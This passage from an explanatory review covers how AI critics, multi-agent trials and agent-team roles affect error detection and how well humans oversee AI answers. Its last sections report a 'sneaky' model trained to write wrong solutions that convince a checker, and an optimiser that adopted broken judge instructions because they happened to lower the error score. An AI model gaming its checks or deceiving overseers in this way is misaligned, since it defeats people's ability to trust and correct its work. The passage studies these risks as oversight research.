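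Repeating the review didn't help. Mahmud ran each of three models five times on each module, with some randomness, and took each model's majority verdict. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points, because all five runs agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules. This fits the prediction that copies of one model add little unless something makes them miss different errors.

Combining different models was somewhat more useful. A vote among three models from different companies only matched the best single model, but disagreement between models showed which modules needed a closer look. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of those. An engineer could accept the verdicts they agreed on and run the other nine modules in a simulator.

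### A mock trial for software flaws

Some systems give copies of a model opposing roles instead of asking them all for a verdict. VulTrial, which Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Let the Trial Begin*, stages a trial over whether a piece of code has a security flaw. A "security researcher" lists possible vulnerabilities, and a "code author" disputes each one or proposes a fix. A "moderator" summarises both sides, and a "review board" decides which claims are valid and how serious they are.

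The test used 435 pairs of C and C++ functions. One function in each pair was vulnerable and the other wasn't, but they shared at least 80% of their text. With GPT-4o, VulTrial classified both functions correctly in 18.6% of pairs, about twice as many as a single agent reasoning step by step (9.2%). Tossing a coin for each function would get both right in 25% of pairs.

Converting the results for pairs into rates for single functions shows what the roles changed. Before removing any roles, the researchers trained the moderator on 50 pairs of examples, so the ablations, the tests that leave out a role, should be compared with the fourth row:

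| System (all with GPT-4o) | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19% | 17% | 0.03 |
| GPTLens, an earlier system with a "critic" | 66% | 62% | 0.04 |
| VulTrial | 60% | 53% | 0.07 |
| VulTrial with trained moderator | 57% | 47% | 0.10 |
| Same, without the code author | 78% | 74% | 0.05 |
| Same, without the moderator | 16% | 15% | 0.01 |
| Same, without the moderator and review board | 96% | 97% | −0.01 |

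The single agent and VulTrial differ mainly in how often they flag code. VulTrial may also be slightly better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones, but with 435 pairs the index has a margin of error of about 0.04 or 0.05. GPT-4o is an old model, so the low scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Widyasari and colleagues conclude that every role is necessary. The code author's contribution is the easiest to understand. With no one to dispute the accusations, the board accepted more of them, both true and false. The evidence for the moderator is questionable because all four results reported for the version without one match, to the second decimal, those for a different version in which three agents had extra training. One of the two sets is probably a mistake.

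More rounds of argument made the system less accurate. The share of pairs in which it classified both functions correctly fell from 22.1% after one round to 18.6% after three, as the code author conceded more of the accusations.

GPTLens shows that giving an AI critic a harsh role doesn't always make it strict. Its critic is supposed to be harsh about the vulnerabilities that other agents report and to doubt their reasoning, but it gave most of the reports high scores, and the system flagged most safe functions. The other agents usually listed six possible flaws per function, so even a fairly strict critic would have had many chances to approve a false one.

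Each role in VulTrial combines a name with a task and a particular set of information. The security researcher must list every potential vulnerability, with the reason and the likely harm. The code author must answer each accusation, and the review board sees the code and the whole argument, then rules on each claim. A name like "review board" might add nothing to these instructions. Removing an agent removed its name, task and output together, so the ablations can't separate their effects. Calling the agents A, B, C and D and keeping everything else the same could isolate the effect of the names.

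This is compatible with the prediction that a specialist persona helps only if it leads a model to make a check it would otherwise skip. The code author's role adds such a check because it requires looking for reasons why the accusation is wrong.

### A safety lead in a team of agents

A role can also determine who is responsible for a problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this in teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that selects which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it couldn't do both. Another was to write a news recommender that had to attract many views and avoid misinformation, which also conflicted.

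Teams usually chose less safe compromises than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's sepsis program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The researchers then tried several changes. These are the average gains in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
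| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a named safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the prompt told reviewers to test the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. Naming one programmer as safety lead worked much better on the sepsis task, except with Claude Opus 4.1, where it made no difference. On the news task, the lead also needed the safety document.

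In the transcripts, agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it, which may explain the result. Many did their own part and left problems in other parts to someone else. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 76% of the gain from the safety lead on the sepsis task, but only 6% of the gain from the document. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in general. The researchers observed these behaviours but didn't assign them, so the 76% doesn't prove that they caused the gain. The link was much weaker on the news task.

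A program can also raise its safety score without getting better at telling sick patients from well ones. One that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis and score 100%. The lead may only have made the team more cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted teams to make the same compromise as a single agent, so the shift was an improvement for that purpose.

This is the best evidence that a role can change what a model does, but it doesn't support expert personas in general. The safety lead had a duty to ensure the whole system met its safety goal, and permission to change any file. The title also named what to look for, as the "Safety Monitor" persona did. Nobody tested the title without the duty and the permission. The role helped because agents could no longer leave the problem to each other. A single model reviewing a paper has no other agent to leave problems to, so calling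 it an expert can't help in this way.

### Checking answers that are usually right

A critic of AI outputs may also have to judge work that human experts find hard. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues tested models on solutions to difficult problems in medicine, science, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language. The models had to decide whether each solution was flawed and, if so, name the error. Among the flawed answers in one medical set, the best model named the error in 80% and a practising clinician in 34%.

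If the clinician is typical, a model that faithfully imitated a clinician would get much worse at this task. The comparison is rough because it involves only one person, and the answer key came from other clinicians, who may have disagreed with that person. On surgical answers, the majority judgment of three clinicians did about as well as the best model.

Deciding that something was wrong was also easier than identifying the error. GPT-4o was about as good as two stronger models at deciding which science solutions were flawed, but worse at naming the errors. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in the argument 40% of the time, and human experts did so 26% of the time.

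A further problem for people who check a model's answers is that they know it is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and were told that its answers were correct most of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to investigate.

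Participants with the list chose the right answer 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting all its answers. Doing research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Several explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI.

This resembles the bias of human reviewers who report fewer errors in a paper when they like its result, but here the expectation comes from the author's record. The record is evidence, so trusting it is often reasonable, but it is least useful in the rare cases that oversight is meant to catch.

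The list of points also shows the limits of a structured prompt. On questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Detailed instructions help only if they direct attention to the errors, and a model that doesn't know why its answer is wrong may be bad at writing such instructions.

### Authors that learn what gets past the critic

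Scientists also try to persuade their reviewers, but they can't submit thousands of versions of a paper to learn which errors a particular referee overlooks. Training a model on a critic's verdicts may have much the same effect as doing so. If a critic misses 5% of flawed answers and its misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 flawed answers gets through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Training that rewards the answers that pass will then reinforce whatever got the flawed ones past the critic.

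Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that would convince a checker. They warn that something similar could happen in debates between models, if an answer that is easy to defend beats a correct one that is hard to explain. The errors in benchmarks, including their own, may therefore differ from the errors of a model that has learned to deceive.

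An AI system can produce misleading results without intending to deceive. In one of Wahi's systems, a second model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the system kept whichever version came closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced all the scoring rules with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. This happened to reduce the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken instructions.

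Peer review research offers little guidance about authors like these, and none of these experiments tested whether an expert persona makes a critic harder to fool. A persona could make the critic easier to fool if an author learned to write what such an expert finds convincing. Wahi's solution was to let mechanical checks overrule the model's approval. For Mahmud's hardware code, the equivalent would be to run the module in a simulator, where a persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result.
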